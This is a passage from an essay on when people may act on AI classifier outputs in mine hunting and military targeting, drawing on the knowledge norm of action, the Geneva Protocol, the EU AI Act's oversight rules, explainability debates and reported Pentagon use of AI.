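John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), defend the stricter view, often called the knowledge norm of action. It applies to choices where the best option depends on whether some proposition is true. In such a choice, they argue, a person may treat the proposition as a reason for acting if and only if the person knows it. In their example, someone holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize and is offered one cent for it. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so a cent is better than nothing. This reasoning is plainly bad, even though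 the ticket is 99.99% likely to lose. In their view, it is bad because the holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

The main rival view is that acting requires only a well-founded probability, weighed against the stakes. This view gives a simpler account of the ticket holder's mistake, which is selling the ticket for one cent when it is worth 50 cents on average.

A captain could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,330 contacts without an alarm were mines. Suppose 500 such contacts lie along a channel. A captain who judged that each one was not a mine, and concluded that the channel was clear, would be reasoning badly on both views. If the misses are independent, the chance that the channel contains at least one mine is about 66%.

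### A 30% alarm and a 70% target

Suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being caused by a mine. Let $c$ be the loss from a dive and $L$ the loss from leaving a mine in place. On the rival view, the operator should order a dive whenever $0.3L > c$. Losing a ship is so much worse than a dive that the decision is easy.

The knowledge norm seems to forbid the dive, because the operator doesn't know that there is a mine. Hawthorne and Stanley respond to cases like this by saying that people can know probabilities. The operator may know that there is a 30% chance of a mine, and that is reason enough to send a diver.

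But then the operator has to know the 30% probability. Someone who read it off an uncalibrated score would not know it, and would not have a well-founded probability either. In practice, the operator therefore needs a record of checked alarms from similar waters on both views.

Now suppose that a soldier is about to fire at a person whom a classifier has identified as a fighter, and that the identification is 70% likely to be right. Let $B$ be the harm prevented by shooting a fighter and $H$ the harm of shooting a civilian. Weighing the stakes favours firing if

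$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If $H$ is four times $B$, the soldier must be more than 80% sure that the target is a fighter, so at 70% the soldier must not fire. If $H$ and $B$ are equal, 70% is enough. If letting a fighter escape would lead to ten deaths and a mistaken shot to one, the threshold falls to 9%, and the soldier could fire at someone who was very probably a civilian. Most people would find that abhorrent, so the rival view needs some further limit on whom a soldier may shoot.

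The knowledge norm alone does not set this limit. If a known 30% chance is a reason to dive, a known 70% chance could be a reason to fire. To rule out the shot, a defender of the norm has to add that shooting this person can be justified only by the fact that they are a fighter, not by a chance that they are. That claim is about what people are owed, and someone who rejects the knowledge norm could accept it too.

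With that addition, the two views differ when probabilities are high. Suppose 99 of the 100 people in a compound are fighters and one is a cook. A classifier that labelled everyone there "fighter" would be 99% accurate, and on the rival view that might be enough to justify shooting one of them at random. On the strengthened knowledge norm it would not be, and the soldier should at least look at the person first. The proportion of fighters in the compound cannot show whether a particular person is a fighter, just as the Blue Bus company's share of the city's buses cannot show whose bus caused a crash.

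Knowledge may not be enough either. Jessica Brown, also writing in 2008, described a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. She should still check the notes before operating, because checking takes little effort and removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster. Stanley has argued elsewhere that knowledge itself depends on the stakes, so the surgeon may not know until she has checked. On either view, a person about to do something irreversible should collect more evidence than a person who can correct a mistake. A shot therefore calls for more evidence than a dive, because a dive is a way of collecting evidence and a shot ends the chance to collect more.

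### What the law asks

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, deals with the second case. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are not civilians or civilian objects, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that an objective is not a military one. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to consider them one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools.

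The duty to verify requires an attacker to do what is feasible, which the United Kingdom, when it ratified the Protocol, took to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. An attacker who did all of that and was still mistaken has not broken this rule, even though the word "verify" seems to demand knowledge, since nobody can verify something false.

The presumption of civilian status has no defined threshold of doubt. The United Kingdom interprets it as applying when substantial doubt remains after the available information is assessed, and says it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the target was a combatant. That standard is closer to justified belief than to knowledge. Identifying someone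 as a combatant with 70% certainty would still fail it on any ordinary reading, because a 30% chance that the person is a civilian is a substantial doubt. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has included a similar presumption since 2023.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a machine's output. The presumption also doesn't help a mine hunter, who may assume that an unidentified object is a mine because nobody is wronged if a diver inspects it and finds a rock.

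The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring explanations. It can cover a hospital's tumour classifier but would not cover a navy's mine classifier, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

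Under the Act as passed, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

A radiologist can satisfy Article 14 without knowing whether a patient has a tumour. The article requires something closer to knowledge of what the label tracks, since someone who understands a system's limitations knows roughly when its labels are wrong. It is less definite about explanations. It mentions available interpretation tools as something to take into account, and a heat map could be one, but a heat map could also lead a radiologist to misinterpret the output by taking the coloured area for the extent of a tumour. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk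 decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this explanation need not describe the classifier's computation.

### Handlers and psychologists

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are mainly useful to the people who design AI systems and find their faults. An engineer who knows why a system made a mistake can repair it faster. The person who deploys the system needs to know when it will work and when it won't, and can learn that without knowing why.

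Wood's kind of prediction is conditional. A commander needs to predict how a drone will behave if it encounters one thing or another. Nobody can say in advance what a drone, or a soldier on foot, will do in an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what is in the tunnel. If the drone operates without supervision, nobody will see an explanation it gives during the mission, and one written beforehand would have to list every object, angle and kind of light it might encounter.

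Where a person does supervise the system, Wood thinks an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably leave out the subtle factors that lead to mistakes, while a full one takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist's training to understand. He also worries that explanations will make systems look easier to use than they are. A military might assume that an operator trained on one system can switch to another, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment. The experiment with drone alerts, in which people shown explanations gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed, suggests that he is right to worry about false confidence.

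Wood would replace the "operator" with a "handler", by analogy with combat dogs. After long training with a dog, a handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave, even without being able to look into its mind. An animal psychologist may understand better why dogs act as they do but still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood puts him on the leash when he hears the one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have to ask "Faster and more frantic than what?" A new sonar operator could have the same trouble with a heat map. Scattered colour on the sand may be a warning sign, but only someone who has seen a few hundred of that classifier's maps could say whether it is unusual.

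The comparison is a good one for mine hunting, where divers regularly tell the operator what was there. It is weaker for targeting, because Buddy's owner finds out within seconds whether there was food, whereas a soldier who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside. Unlike Buddy, a classifier can also be replaced overnight by a software update with one that fails in different cases, and its handler's experience may then mislead them.

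Wood may also separate predicting from explaining too sharply. In Müller's review of experiments with saliency maps, the maps helped most with wrong predictions when people's task was to judge the AI, which is also the handler's task. Wood accepts that explanations might supplement good teamwork, and they seem best suited to training, because trainees have time to compare maps with results.

He also assumes that militaries acting in good faith will set their weapons to avoid false alarms, even if they miss more targets, because of the presumption of civilian status. Mine-hunting software is usually set the opposite way, so the two kinds of operator need to predict different failures. Mine-hunting operators mostly have to catch false alarms, while weapon operators should worry more about the rare false alarm that gets someone killed.

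### Stating reasons for an attack

The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that commanders need to understand the basis of a machine's recommendation. Police officers have to state their grounds for an arrest, and in war, too, the legality of an attack often depends on the explanation a state or commander gives for it.

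The argument rests on three duties. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when civilians temporarily lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. US naval guidance says that international law doesn't define direct participation, and calls for an honest determination based on all available relevant facts. A commander can hardly make that determination without knowing which facts led to the system's output. Commanders must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Germany has said that this advantage can't be calculated in the abstract, so a commander who accepted a system's calculation might be giving up a judgement that the law assigns to a person. Finally, commanders must verify their targets, which is difficult if they don't know what information the system used to identify a target or how it weighed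 that information.

These are strong reasons to want the evidence behind a recommendation, but weaker reasons to want a post-hoc explanation of a classifier. Suppose software labels a vehicle "rocket launcher" and the commander then sees the launcher in a drone's video feed. The commander can give good reasons for the attack without knowing which pixels produced the label. If the label is the only evidence, the commander can cite the classifier's track record. A heat map would add little, because it shows which part of the image influenced the label, and a lawyer would want to know what was in that part.

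The argument is strongest when the label stands for a judgement. Anyone can compare the label "rocket launcher" with a picture, but "taking a direct part in hostilities" depends on what a person is doing and why, so a commander given only that label has nothing to compare it with. For such a label, the explanation has to give facts that the commander can check, such as where the person went and what they carried.

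A bill in the US House of Representatives takes this approach. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members introduced it in July 2026, and it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. Roxanne never made this kind of independent check on her fuel gauge, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the AI. However, the proposal is still only a bill, and the check would take time.

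### Three minutes per target

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves less time to intervene. A Russian summary of the coverage, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), adds that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has the time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

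The law and policy site Just Security quotes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted in a lawsuit in June 2026. According to the declaration, a government version of the chatbot Grok contributed to workflows in Maven, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software platform, that were used to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. One team checking these targets in turn, day and night, would have had 2.9 minutes for each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target. The quoted text doesn't specify how many people checked the targets, or whether they had done so before the 96 hours began, so these figures show the scale of the task but not how long anyone spent on it.

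It also doesn't specify what the AI did. Contributing to a workflow could mean recognising a launcher in an image or summarising a document. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, has confirmed that they used "a variety of advanced AI tools", which is no more specific. Even the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee did not have a clear understanding of how AI was being used, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. In some cases, records of its use may not exist. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a critical commentary, reports that when people asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. None of this establishes that a classifier's mistake caused any particular strike.

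The Pentagon counts the speed as a success. In testimony to a House committee in May 2026, an official named Stanley (2026), who is not the philosopher, listed the shorter time needed to synchronise targeting among AI's achievements in the Iran campaign. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force. With three minutes per target, a person could formally make each decision but have little opportunity to exercise judgement.

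This matters for the legal duty too, because what is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with a missile approaching can do little in the seconds it has. But a headquarters that chooses to approve 500 targets a day has set its own deadline, and it would be strange if it could make verification unfeasible, and so no longer required, by working faster. Time pressure also makes explanations less useful. Factory workers with a reference picture could check a marked part in seconds, but an operator may have to make a phone call to find out whether a building is still a barracks.

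### What a team can know

If no single person has time to check everything, the task may not have to fall to one person. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that knowledge in a modern headquarters emerges from the interaction of people, models, interfaces and communications networks, rather than residing solely in a commander or analyst. Pfaff therefore wants militaries to assess both the model's accuracy and how well the whole arrangement fits the environment it operates in.

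In Pfaff's opening example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They tell the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and revise their view as the evidence comes in. He proposes to measure three kinds of fit: whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it helps people form plausible hypotheses, and whether feedback improves their decisions over time.

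Pfaff offers this as a complement to reliabilism, which he thinks works poorly for plans and forecasts. A plan that fails may still have been the best one available, so a record of successes and failures is weak evidence of its quality. This objection hardly applies to a mine classifier, since a diver can check its label. Pfaff accepts that judging a classifier is simple in concept, because people can review the sensor data to confirm that a tank is a tank. In practice, they may be no better than the classifier at telling a mine from a rock in a sonar image. His third measure is the most useful for mine hunting. Even with good software, a navy has a poor arrangement if it never tells its operators and engineers what the divers found.

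Philosophers and anthropologists have long asked whether a team can literally know something that none of its members knows. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins described how a US Navy crew fixed its ship's position near land. Some sailors took the bearings of landmarks, another recorded them, and another plotted the lines on a chart. Nobody did the whole calculation, but at the end the plotter could see the position on the chart and tell the captain, so the team produced knowledge that individuals then held.

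The harder case is information that no one puts together. Suppose an engineer knows that the classifier confuses mines with oil drums, a survey office knows that there are drums in a certain bay, and an operator in that bay has just received an alarm. Together they have enough information to tell that the alarm is unsafe, but none of them realizes it. Alexander Bird has argued that a community can know things its members have forgotten, as long as the information remains accessible, for instance in a journal. Jennifer Lackey replies that a group cannot properly act on something that none of its members is aware of. Lackey's requirement seems better for deciding when to act, because however good the navy's files are, they will not stop the operator from sending a diver to a drum.

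An institution can solve this problem without making every operator an expert. If the survey office marks the drums on the operator's display, or a trials unit reports that alarms in this bay are right one time in ten, the operator can know these things by being told, which is how people know most things. The operator doesn't have to repeat the trials, but needs some reason to think that the people who ran them were competent. An explanation of the classifier can reach the operator in the same way. An engineer who has tested hundreds of heat maps could tell the operator that the system mistakes drums for mines, which would be more useful to the operator than the maps.

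In Wood's main example of failed teamwork, such information did not get through. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, and says that opaque software was not the cause. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members were telling the captain that it was descending towards the ship.
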